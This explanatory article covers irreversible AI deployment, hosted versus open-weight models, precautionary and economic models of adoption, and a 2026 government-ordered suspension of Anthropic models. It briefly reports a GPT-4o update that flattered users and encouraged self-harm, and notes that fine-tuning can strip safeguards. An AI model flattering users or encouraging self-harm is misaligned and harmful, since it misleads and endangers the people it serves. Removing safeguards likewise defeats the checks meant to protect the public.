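# Irreversible AI Deployment and the Choice Between Prohibition and Mitigation

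## What it means for an AI deployment to be irreversible

An AI deployment is irreversible when nobody can withdraw the system, stop its use or reverse its effects soon enough to matter and without unacceptable losses. Irreversibility is a matter of degree. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can switch it off within hours, while a developer that has published a model for download cannot recall the copies. Developers and governments usually have to decide whether to forbid a system, or allow it with safeguards and correct mistakes as they appear, before they know what harm it will do. Allowing it with safeguards depends on those mistakes still being correctable.

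### Basic terms

An AI model is a program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Its behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. An AI system is one or more models plus other software, such as a chat window and a content filter. Deployment means putting a system to use, for the public or inside one organisation. For example, a bank deploys a chatbot when it starts using it to answer customers.

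A hosted model runs on the servers of its provider or of a partner, so the provider can change or end access. People use it through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests, and they never hold the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by a large group of researchers, lists Anthropic's Claude 4 as an example. Open weights are weights that a developer has published for anyone to download, run and modify, as Meta did with Llama 4.

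The survey sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to unrestricted releases of weights, training data and code. A model can be at more than one level. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) records that users could reach DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, through the developer's API, through third parties, or by running it themselves. If DeepSeek shut down its own service, people could still use the model in the other two ways.

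A prohibition bars everyone from building, releasing or operating an AI system or capability, or from putting it to a particular use, whatever safeguards they offer. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose a ceiling, C ≤ C_max, under which nobody should build or deploy a system whose capability C exceeds the maximum, even for a few vetted users. Mitigation means allowing a system but reducing its harm through safeguards, monitoring, liability or later correction. For example, a provider might keep its chatbot online but filter out instructions for making weapons.

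In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) compared three policies for open model weights in *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*: restricting the weights of powerful models, monitoring the field while building the capacity to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. The agency recommended against restriction.

A bright-line rule has a fixed trigger, and its consequence applies without case-by-case judgment to any system that meets it. Prohibitions often take this form, but the consequence can be milder. Toh and Jain cite US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to inform the government if they used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps) to train a model, but allowed them to continue.

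A red line is harder to define than to apply. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a review of work by the governance scholar Matthijs Maas, reports that he is doubtful about banning AI techniques because most also have harmless uses. He says red lines have a better historical record, but their drafters must first specify the harm they want to avoid. One red line that seems to be gaining support would keep military AI out of nuclear command and control.

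A decision is ex ante if someone makes it before release, when the harm is still uncertain, and ex post if they make it afterwards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, recommends an ex ante decision for open weights. Before publishing, the developer sorts the model into a green, yellow or red zone, and suspends the release of a red model until a new evaluation. The trigger for suspension is not entirely fixed, because the framework also advises setting the thresholds by an overall judgement of the model's abilities, its likely users, the setting and society's capacity to absorb harm.

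### The system, its use and its effects

Three things may need undoing after a deployment. The first is the system itself, which consists of the copies of the model, including versions that other people have modified. The second is its use by the people and institutions that have come to rely on it. The third is its effects, which include the texts, images, code and advice it has already produced and any injuries that followed.

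A deployment can be easy to reverse in one of these senses and impossible to reverse in another. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then returned to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses the episode as its example of a release that a developer could take back. The rollback restored the earlier system, but it could not help any user who had already acted on the new version's advice.

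Reliance on an AI system can make its deployment hard to reverse even when the system is easy to stop. Suppose a welfare office lets a hosted model sort its applications and, over two years, loses the staff who used to do the work. The provider can still end the service at once, but the office cannot return to its old procedure until it has hired and trained new people. Conversely, use of a model can fade without anyone's intervention even though its copies cannot be retrieved. An outdated open-weight model, for example, may remain on thousands of hard drives after nearly everyone has switched to better ones. Whether those copies matter depends on what the model can do.

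The effects of a deployment depend least on whether the model can be shut down. If someone has used a model to make a false photograph and other people have shared it, shutting down the model prevents it from making more, but the first photograph stays in circulation.

### What a provider can still do after release

Toh and Jain point out that a developer who hosts a model can monitor its use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model, but loses all of these controls over any copy that someone has downloaded.

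| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | The provider can log requests and look for patterns of abuse. | The developer sees nothing of a copy that runs on a private machine. It can study modified versions that people post publicly. |
| Limit | The provider can cap requests, filter inputs and outputs, and exclude users by age or country. | Users can switch off any filter that came with the model. Licence terms are hard to enforce. |
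| Patch | One fix reaches every user. | A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. |
| Revoke | The provider can block an account at any time. | The developer cannot take access away. |
| Retire | The provider stops serving the model, and users have no copy to fall back on. | Hosting sites can remove the files. Existing copies keep working. |

Regulators of ordinary products distinguish withdrawal, which stops further supply, from recall, which also retrieves or disables what users already have. Ending access to a hosted model does both. A developer that has released open weights can at most withdraw them, and even that may fail. NTIA's *Background*, another chapter of its 2024 report, gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

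Removing a model's files from the main hosting sites still puts a significant barrier in front of casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though motivated ones can find a copy elsewhere. Hardware costs also limit who can run large models. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, took at least eight specialised processors worth about $200,000 in total. Models of this size tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests are more likely to reach them. But Solaiman and colleagues also describe small versions of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that run on a personal computer, and neither file removal nor hardware cost does much to restrict their use.

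The controls on a hosted model have gaps. A provider sees users' requests but little of what they do with the answers. Determined attackers regularly get past filters. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it further on their own examples. Customers have used this to remove the model's safeguards, although the provider can detect the attempt and cut them off. Someone could also steal the weights, and the provider would then have no more control over the stolen copy than over an open model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identified no publicly confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025.

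Developers cannot control a model once it has been downloaded, so any protection must be built in before release. Tse and colleagues consider removing hazardous material from the training data one of the most durable defences, because users cannot reactivate what the model never learned, though they can still supply the missing information later. A little fine-tuning removes safety training applied at the end of development.

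They also stress that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are public. Z.AI took advantage of this by releasing its model GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested it in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access through an API, and finally it released the weights. Until that last step, the company could have stopped and reversed course. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open "option value".

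### The Collingridge dilemma

Controls help most once people know what is wrong, but they tend to find out late. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in England, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that to avoid a technology's harm, people must know that it is or will be harmful and be able to change it, but they seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at the same time. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", he wrote, and once the need is obvious, change has become expensive and slow.

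Collingridge's example was the motor car, as *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today the harms are plain, but change is difficult because the car has become entrenched. Other technologies have developed around it, so changing one requires changing many others.

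*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) argues that AI worsens the dilemma, because companies keep deploying systems in high-stakes sectors where people may notice the damage only after it has become serious. NTIA found a version of it in open-weight models. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so the evidence that would justify withholding a model may arrive only after its release.

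The Collingridge dilemma applies differently to the three things that may need undoing: a system's use, the system itself, and its effects. Control over use fades gradually, as Collingridge described, because people arrange their work around the system. Control over the system need not fade while a provider hosts it, but a developer that publishes the weights gives up that control almost at once, when it knows least about what people will do with the model. Control over effects largely ends when an output reaches someone who can copy it or act on it.

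Genus and Stirling (2018) complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that later authors cite Collingridge's dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his work, much of which concerns remedies. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct. By his definition, a decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage, which they can repair quickly and at little expense. He also recommended keeping several options open, and choosing those with low fixed costs when nobody can tell what a remedy would cost. He treated long lead times, large units, heavy capital requirements and specialised infrastructure as warning signs.

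Collingridge's response differs from the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against serious harm. He wanted people to keep trying things, in steps small enough to undo.

Croy objects that making a technology easy to correct costs money, and that nobody knows early on how much. In 1908 no one could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution. A developer cannot spend everything on finding and fixing errors, and deciding how much to spend requires the foresight that Collingridge said was missing. The mistakes may turn out to be trivial, and when a problem is urgent, such as finding a cure for AIDS, a less flexible route may be reasonable. Croy thinks foresight comes in degrees, and that people in 1990 could forecast the consequences of the electric car much better than people in 1908 could forecast those of the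 car. He wants some of the options under development to be easy to correct, but would not require this of all of them.

The objection is only a partial argument against keeping an AI model hosted. A company that already serves a model knows what it pays for monitoring, filters and patches. What the public loses when the weights stay closed is much harder to estimate. These losses, such as independent research, private use on people's own machines, or versions in languages that large companies neglect, are about as uncertain beforehand as the harms.

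### Four questions for every case

Collingridge's definition of an easily corrected decision leads to four questions, which apply to a drug or an industrial chemical as well as to an AI model:

1. How fast could someone stop it?
2. How completely could they stop it?
3. What did stopping it cost, and who paid?
4. What harm remained afterwards?

A deployment can be stopped quickly without being stopped completely. The time needed to stop it also includes the time before anyone notices that something is wrong, which may be far longer than the time it takes to act.

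The GPT-4o update does well on the first two questions. OpenAI controlled the servers, so it could replace the faulty version for everyone and did the work of reverting it. Only any harm the update had caused while it was live remained. The company's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, is harder to withdraw. Casper and colleagues put its downloads at more than three million a month from a single hosting site. If a serious danger came to light, OpenAI could ask such sites to remove the files, but it could not recall existing copies, and the people who had built on the model would have to replace them. The remaining harm would depend on what the model could do for someone who misused it. OpenAI examined this in advance by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes, and reported that the result stayed below its threshold for high capability.

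## How irreversibility changes the decision

Legal scholars and economists have tried to work out how much weight a government should give irreversibility when it chooses between prohibition and mitigation. The legal debate began with the precautionary principle, and the economic debate began with the value of waiting for information.

### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle grew out of West German environmental policy in the 1970s, and writers have since produced more than twenty definitions of it. The best known is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under it, governments should not wait for full certainty before acting against serious or irreversible damage. This is a weak version of the principle, since it covers only measures that are worth their cost and does not assign the burden of proof.

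Strong versions of the precautionary principle specify who bears the burden of proof. The Wingspread Statement, signed in 1998 by 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists, put it on whoever wants to go ahead. The statement called for precaution against any threat to health or the environment, however small, and did not mention cost. In 2002 the environmental campaigner Brent Blackwelder went further, arguing that no activity that risks significant damage should go ahead until science shows that the damage will not occur.

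A regulator following the Rio version could require filters or a staged release for an AI model without proof that the model was dangerous, provided these steps cost little compared with the harm they might prevent. Under Blackwelder's version, the regulator would have to ban every general-purpose model, because nobody can list all the uses people will find for one, let alone prove each harmless.

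European industry groups have promoted a rival "innovation principle" since 2013. Its modest form only requires lawmakers to consider how much innovation a rule would prevent, and a supporter of the Rio version of the precautionary principle can agree to that. The American writer Adam Thierer defends a more extreme form, permissionless innovation, which lets people try any new technology unless someone makes a compelling case that it will do serious harm. Society deals with any problems later, so this approach works only if the problems can still be dealt with by then.

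### Sunstein's two meanings of irreversibility

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle, but in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he proposed a narrower Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When regulators know little about how likely or how large a risk is, they should be willing to pay extra now to keep the ability to prevent irreversible harm until they know more. He compared this to buying a financial option, which gives the holder the right, but not the duty, to make a trade later.

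The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the underlying idea in 1974, using the example of building on wilderness. A developer who waits can still build later, but once the land is built on, nobody can restore it if it turns out to have been more valuable wild. Even a decision-maker who is indifferent to risk should therefore demand more than a small expected profit from an irreversible project. The extra amount is the option value of waiting. It depends on learning, because if nobody will know more next year than today, waiting has only drawbacks.

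In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), Sunstein pointed out that every loss is irreversible in a trivial sense, because time runs in one direction. He distinguished two meanings that matter more. One is lost flexibility, which he thought fitted climate change because a society that delays may have fewer and more expensive choices later. The other is the loss of something unique that no payment can replace, such as a species.

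Both kinds of irreversibility occur with AI. A welfare office that has lost the staff who used to sort its applications has lost flexibility, but could rebuild it with enough time and money. If a user dies after following a chatbot's advice, no amount of money can undo the death. Option value is a good guide to the first case, where a regulator can ask how much to spend on keeping the old procedure available. It helps less with the second, because someone may refuse to accept a death in exchange for cheaper customer service even if they know the exact odds and expect to learn nothing more.

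### Risks on both sides

Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle, in *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that there are risks on all sides. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. A regulator who keeps a medicine off the market until its safety is certain protects some patients from side effects while others die of the disease. Taken literally, the principle would forbid both the technology and the ban, so no one can use it to decide what to do.

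A ban can also cause irreversible losses. Suppose a regulator forbids an AI system that reads medical scans, and two years later evidence shows that it was safe. The regulator can lift the ban in a day, but this does not restore the time that patients lost while their tumours went unnoticed, or the money that companies spent on complying.

Precaution can be irreversible too, but the harm from a mistaken ban often ends sooner than the harm from a mistaken release. Under a mistaken ban, society loses the benefits of the technology for the years the ban is in force, while a mistaken release of open weights can go on causing damage long after everyone has recognised the mistake. The difference shrinks if the ban is hard to repeal or if the people who could have built the technology move on to other work.

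### Weighing mistaken bans against mistaken approvals

Regulators can use signal detection theory to weigh the mistake of allowing a harmful AI system against the mistake of banning a safe one. Suppose a safety test gives each system a score. Harmful systems tend to score higher than safe ones, but the two groups overlap. A regulator picks a cutoff and bans every system that scores above it. A lower cutoff catches more harmful systems but also bans more safe ones.

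For any score, one can ask how many times more often harmful systems produce it than safe ones do. The regulator minimises the expected cost of mistakes by banning a system when that ratio exceeds

(probability of safe × cost of a mistaken ban) ÷ (probability of harmful × cost of a mistaken approval).

Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1, but also does damage of 4 if it is harmful. A mistaken ban loses 1 and a mistaken approval loses 3. If one system in five is harmful, the threshold likelihood ratio for a ban is (0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 3), or about 1.3. Suppose also that the regulator has a mediocre test, on which both groups' scores follow a bell curve and harmful systems score one standard deviation higher on average. The regulator should then set a cutoff that bans 58% of harmful systems and 22% of safe ones.

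Suppose the loss from a mistaken approval is 40 instead of 3. The threshold falls to 0.1, and the best cutoff bans more than 99% of harmful systems along with 96% of safe ones. The test result hardly matters, so the regulator may as well act without waiting for it. This is the advice of the Rio version, derived here from ordinary cost-benefit reasoning. If mistaken bans are much worse than mistaken approvals, the same reasoning favors approval without delay. The weak precautionary principle and the modest innovation principle are therefore compatible, and which one applies depends on the losses from each kind of error.

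A mistaken approval does more harm when deployment is irreversible, because the regulator cannot withdraw the system to prevent further damage. The regulator also loses the chance to decide again with a better test.

People who distrust the test must rely on their own estimates of the odds and the possible losses. Small differences in those estimates can lead one group to favour no restrictions and another to favour a shutdown. Earlier alarms about new technologies, both true and false, can inform estimates of the odds. The losses are harder to agree on, and they differ for each measure, such as a filter, a cap on users or a full ban. For a general-purpose model, the list of possible losses is never complete because people keep finding new uses. Someone who holds that no benefit could justify a certain harm is in effect treating that loss as infinite, so no test result will change their answer.

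### When a sector cannot switch back

The signal detection calculation describes a single decision, but society can adopt a technology gradually and watch what happens. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster happens, only some of the sectors that switched can return to the old technology. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of secondary education, where schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm pupils.

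Before any disaster has happened, sector i should adopt the new technology if

αᵢQ_N − Q_O > μ × λ × ηᵢ × [ Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δᵢ − αᵢ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) ].

The left side is the gain per year from adopting now, and the right side is the expected loss per year. Q_O and Q_N are the quality of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the rate at which society discounts the future.

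| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| αᵢQ_N − Q_O | Extra output that sector i gets from the new technology |
| μ | Probability, on present evidence, that the technology will prove disastrous |
| λ | Rate at which the disaster arrives, if one is coming |
| ηᵢ | Probability that sector i cannot switch back |
| Q_O/(ρ − g_O) | Present value of the old technology's output, which a trapped sector gives up |
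| (δᵢ − αᵢ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N) | Present value of the damage to a trapped sector beyond what the new technology produces for it |

The probability of being trapped, ηᵢ, multiplies the whole loss. If it were zero, the right side would be zero too, and a sector should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive, however bad the possible disaster.

Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrative values show how much ηᵢ, the chance of being trapped, matters. They set ηᵢ at 50%, the initial probability of disaster, μ, at 20%, and the expected wait for it at 20 years. The old technology grows at 2% a year, the new one at 2.6%, and the discount rate is 4%. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and the new technology is about 13% more productive. In a sector where the damage would be three times the new technology's output, the gain from adopting is then 0.13 a year and the expected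 loss is 0.44, both measured against the old technology's output, so the sector should wait. If ηᵢ were 5%, the expected loss would be 0.04 and the sector should adopt. The break-even chance is about 14%.

In this model, a sector that can switch back suffers no damage because it switches at the moment of the disaster. The condition therefore accounts for irreversible use but not irreversible effects. A real school or hospital would take time to notice the problem, and people harmed before then would stay harmed. For such cases, the right side of the inequality is too small.

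With the same values, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new technology grows at 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the damage grows with the technology's abilities, and a short delay gives up little of the benefit when most of it lies far in the future. This holds only when the potential damage is large, and in sectors where it is small, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner.

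Private firms adopt AI too early because each counts only the damage it would bear itself. A government could correct this by taxing each sector separately, with higher taxes where adoption is more likely to be irreversible, but it would need detailed knowledge of the damage. A uniform tax requires less information and delays adoption in every sector, but it cannot change the order in which sectors adopt, which can be badly wrong. For instance, a social media company might profit from AI disinformation that damages democracy, and would then be among the first to adopt.

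Acemoglu and Lensman propose a temporary ban on some uses of a technology, which itself stays legal. Sectors with potential damage below a threshold may use it freely, while the most harmful sectors must wait until a set date. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some combination of threshold and date is better than no regulation, assuming that all sectors gain equally from the technology and are equally likely to be unable to stop using it. They do not prove that every temporary ban helps, and one with a badly chosen date could do more harm than good. A provider can help enforce the ban only while it hosts the model. After that, the government has to police users.

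### A worked example

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches different advice with a model small enough to work through by hand. A planner decides how widely society will use an AI technology in each of two periods. Full use brings a benefit of 1 per period. With probability m the technology is harmful, and full use then also causes damage of 4, for a net loss of 3. The planner counts second-period results at 0.9 of their value. (These numbers are one illustration; the model works with others.)

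The planner can discover harm only if people use the technology. If the technology is harmful and a share x of possible users adopt it in the first period, the planner finds out before the second period with probability x. Full use always reveals the harm, and half use reveals it half the time.

Suppose first that adoption is reversible. Full use has an expected payoff of 1 − 4m in the first period. If the technology proves harmful, the planner stops it and gets nothing in the second period. If it proves safe, which has probability 1 − m, everyone keeps using it. The total is

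(1 − 4m) + 0.9(1 − m),

which is positive as long as m is below 1.9/4.9, or about 39%. Without any chance to learn, the planner would refuse the technology once m passed 25%. Between 25% and 39% the planner expects to lose in the first period and accepts this as the price of finding out. Partial use never does better than the best of full use and no use.

Now suppose that whoever adopts in the first period can never stop. If the planner discovers harm, the early adopters go on losing 3 per unit of use. If not, the planner extends the technology to everyone. The expected total is

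(x + 0.9)(1 − 4m) + 2.7m × x(1 − x).

The first part is the planner's expected payoff if a share x adopts now and everyone later, with no learning. The second part is the value of learning, which is the product of the probability of discovering harm (m × x), the share of users the planner can still protect (1 − x), and the discounted loss that each unit of protection avoids (2.7). This value is zero if nobody adopts now, because the planner learns nothing, and also if everyone does, because nobody is left to protect.

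The expected payoff is highest when the share in use is x = ½ + (1 − 4m)/(5.4m), provided that value lies between 0 and 1. Immediate full use is best only if m is at most 1/6.7, or about 15%. As m rises above that, the best share falls steadily, to about 68% when m is 20% and 50% when m is 25%. When m reaches about 29%, even the best partial rollout has an expected payoff of zero, and the best share drops abruptly from 41% to zero.

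| Probability of harm | Best first-period use, reversible | Expected payoff | Best first-period use, irreversible | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | 1.41 | Full | 1.14 |
| 20% | Full | 0.92 | 68% | 0.43 |
| 25% | Full | 0.68 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 30% | Full | 0.43 | None | 0 |
| 40% | None | 0 | None | 0 |

Some formulas in the 2024 draft give different figures for the same inputs: 61% as the limit for reversible adoption, 33% as the point where irreversible adoption should end, and 94% as the best share when m is 20%. These figures do not follow from the draft's own payoffs, which give the figures above. The correction does not change the qualitative conclusions that learning through use generally favours faster adoption, and favours it more strongly if adoption is reversible. Those conclusions also appear in the abstract of the version that Gans (2025) published under the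 same title.

At a 30% probability of harm, the planner should give a reversible technology to everyone and an irreversible one to nobody, even though the two are equally dangerous and equally useful. At 20%, the ability to reverse course is worth 0.92 − 0.43, or about half of one period's full benefit. The irreversible version would have to be about 28% more useful to make up for losing that ability. A developer could compare hosting a model with publishing its weights in the same way, though a published model may also do more damage because users can remove its safeguards.

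Lasting safeguards can change the decision as much as reversibility does. If mitigation cut the damage from 4 to 2, immediate full use of an irreversible technology would be best up to a 34% probability of harm instead of 15%, and some use would be worthwhile up to about 55%.

Some technologies cannot be partially adopted. A developer cannot publish an AI model's weights for only 68% of users, because anyone can pass on a copy. It can, however, host the model for a period and publish the weights only if no harm appears, as Z.AI did when it released GLM-5.3 in stages. In the formal model, hosting first gives the same payoff as if the decision were reversible, provided that hosted use reveals everything that matters. It may not, because people who fine-tune a downloaded model can do things with it that the provider would have blocked on its own servers.

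### Learning from use and learning from tests

Acemoglu and Lensman favour delay, and Gans often favours speed, because they disagree about how people discover harm. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, every year without a disaster makes one less likely, even if hardly anyone uses the technology, whereas in Gans's model people learn nothing from the passage of time alone. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

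If Gans is right, a pause is pointless unless someone uses it to learn. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, states that "the case for a pause is a case for learning about those harms". His examples of harms that are hard to assess in advance are misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers.

The dispute is factual, and the answer depends on the harm. Before release, a developer can test whether a model gives usable instructions for making a weapon, as OpenAI did when it fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b for harmful purposes. It is much harder to test whether millions of people will come to depend on a chatbot over several years. Gans thinks testing works best where the laboratory resembles the world outside, as it often does for drugs and buildings, and worst where the outcome depends on how people change their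 behaviour. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might help society learn, and suggest studying experiments in a few sectors.

Gans also considers a test that can reveal harm before anyone uses the technology. The test catches a harmful technology with probability c and never condemns a safe one. With the same numbers as before, irreversible adoption and a 20% probability of harm, waiting one period for the result has an expected payoff of 0.18 + 0.54c, compared with 0.38 for immediate full use. Waiting is better if the test catches more than 37% of real harms. To beat the best partial rollout, from which the planner also learns, the test has to catch more than 47%.

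A test can also make it worthwhile to adopt a technology that the planner would otherwise reject. At a 30% probability of harm, irreversible adoption was not worthwhile at any scale. If a test catches more than 22% of real harms, the planner should replace the permanent ban with a temporary one, wait for the test, and adopt after a clean result. In practice the threshold would be higher than 22%, because real tests sometimes give false alarms on safe systems.

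Testing is less urgent when a technology is reversible. If the probability of harm is below 25%, the planner should start using the technology while the test runs, and stop if the test reveals harm. Above 25%, the planner should wait for the test. The case for compulsory testing before release is therefore strongest when nobody can undo the deployment and the harm would show up in a laboratory. Developers' capability thresholds, which tie stronger safeguards to test results, depend on the harm showing up in testing.

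Gans (2024), in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, recommends small experiments to discover harms that appear only in use, while the damage can still be limited. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose that a regulator first decide whether to allow immediate release or require a trial in a regulatory sandbox, a restricted setting for experiments. After a trial, the regulator would use the results to choose between public release and withdrawal. They argue that taxing developers for expected harm would work less well, because developers differ in how dangerous they think their products are and the regulator cannot see what they believe.

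A trial of this kind must itself be reversible, so the company should run it on a hosted model and not release the weights.

### Speed limits

With most technologies, some harms emerge through use and others with time. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. The firm learns both from scaling up and as time passes, and it may know more than the regulator. It is also too eager to scale up, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure than society does.

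They recommend a cap on the technology's scale that changes as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows. The firm can choose any scale up to the cap and pays nothing. This policy gives the best guaranteed result across all the ways the firm might learn and all the degrees of eagerness the model allows.

The reason is that an eager firm stays below the cap only when it sees enough value in waiting for more news. Society has more to lose from a mistake than the firm does, so it benefits from waiting too. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, every other policy with the same guarantee could later give the regulator reason to abandon it. This matters because a firm that expects the regulator to abandon a rule may act to make that happen.

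Prohibition is a cap of zero. A regulator can raise the cap if the evidence is reassuring. If the evidence is bad, the regulator leaves the cap where it is, which stops growth but does not remove what the firm has already built. A regulator cannot cap the number of copies of an open-weight model, so it would have to cap the abilities of the models that developers may publish.

A slower pace also gives people time to develop safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend their model to a technology that may change from harmful to safe while society waits, but is less likely to do so the larger its scale. A speed limit is still the best policy in this version, though the regulator has to recalculate it. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

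In hindsight, some judge the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments to have been premature. They argue that the more powerful systems built since then have not caused significant harm and that scaling has taught people a great deal. Their judgment is reasonable for harms that would have become visible by now, but the record so far is weaker evidence about harms that take many years to appear or need abilities that no model yet has.

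### Where the models stop helping

The two-period example assumes that the planner survives the first period and can use what it has learned. This makes sense for misinformation or bad medical advice. But if the first disaster could kill a large part of the population, there might be no second period in which to use the lesson. Accordingly, the journal's account of Gans's argument limits his disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman to risks that do not threaten human existence.

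When the possible damage is very large, the decision also depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate. With damage of 100 instead of 4, full use of an irreversible technology is best only if the probability of harm is below about 0.5%, and no use is worthwhile above about 1.2%. For a reversible technology, that upper limit is 1.9%. Experts could easily disagree by more than the differences between these thresholds. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that they assume a society with no aversion to risk. They cite work by economist Charles Jones in which the case for using a dangerous but productive AI depends largely on the degree of risk aversion.

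Another weakness of the example is its assumption that full use for one period always reveals the harm. If a harm takes three periods to appear, a first period without visible harm is weak evidence of safety, and a planner who then expands the technology may lock everyone into it. This favours longer trials, or tests for early signs of the harm. The decision depends on the chance of noticing the harm in time, which may be much lower for slow effects on learning or employment than for a sudden wave of fraud.

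Finally, Gans's planner controls all use of the technology, and Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a single firm, but real developers have competitors. Suppose there is a 20% probability of harm and a pre-release test catches 90% of real harms. Waiting for the test then has an expected payoff of 0.67, against 0.38 for an immediate irreversible release, an advantage of 0.29. If there is an 80% chance that a rival will release an equivalent model anyway, waiting makes a difference only in the other 20% of cases, and the advantage shrinks to about 0.06. A modest loss of customers would outweigh it. For the same reason, the marginal risk of the developer's own release, meaning the risk it adds to that of the tools people already have, is small.

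Every developer can reason this way about the others, so they may all release early even though each would prefer that everyone wait. A rule that bound all of them would restore the full advantage of waiting. A national ban cannot do this if foreign developers keep publishing comparable weights, because people inside the country can download them.

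## A hosted model switched off: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A government can stop a hosted model with an order to one company. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted the two newest models of the American developer Anthropic, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers worldwide. According to *Fable’s Return and Fallout* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, this was the first time a government had caused a publicly available model to be suspended.

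### From release to return

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model, which can find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use, and Anthropic ran it behind classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defending software against attack.

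Accounts differ on what the government thought of the release. A person close to Anthropic says in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) that the government tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved it. An administration official says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Effective immediately, it required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic announced the same evening that it was disabling both models for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) describes timing the shutdown with a script that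 sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. At 9:59 p.m. he got an error message that recommended Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed the company to restore Mythos 5 to a list of US organisations. The list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) notes that all other organisations still needed a licence. Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown, and to the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft soon after.

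### Why an order about foreigners stopped everyone

Under US export law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as a "deemed export". To comply, Anthropic would therefore have had to know the nationality of each user, including those in the United States, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Some of its own employees were also foreign nationals.

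Business customers made the problem harder. A company may build a model into an internal tool that hundreds of employees use through one account, so the provider cannot tell who sent a request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's advice to such companies, warned that indirect use by a foreign employee or contractor could also count as an export.

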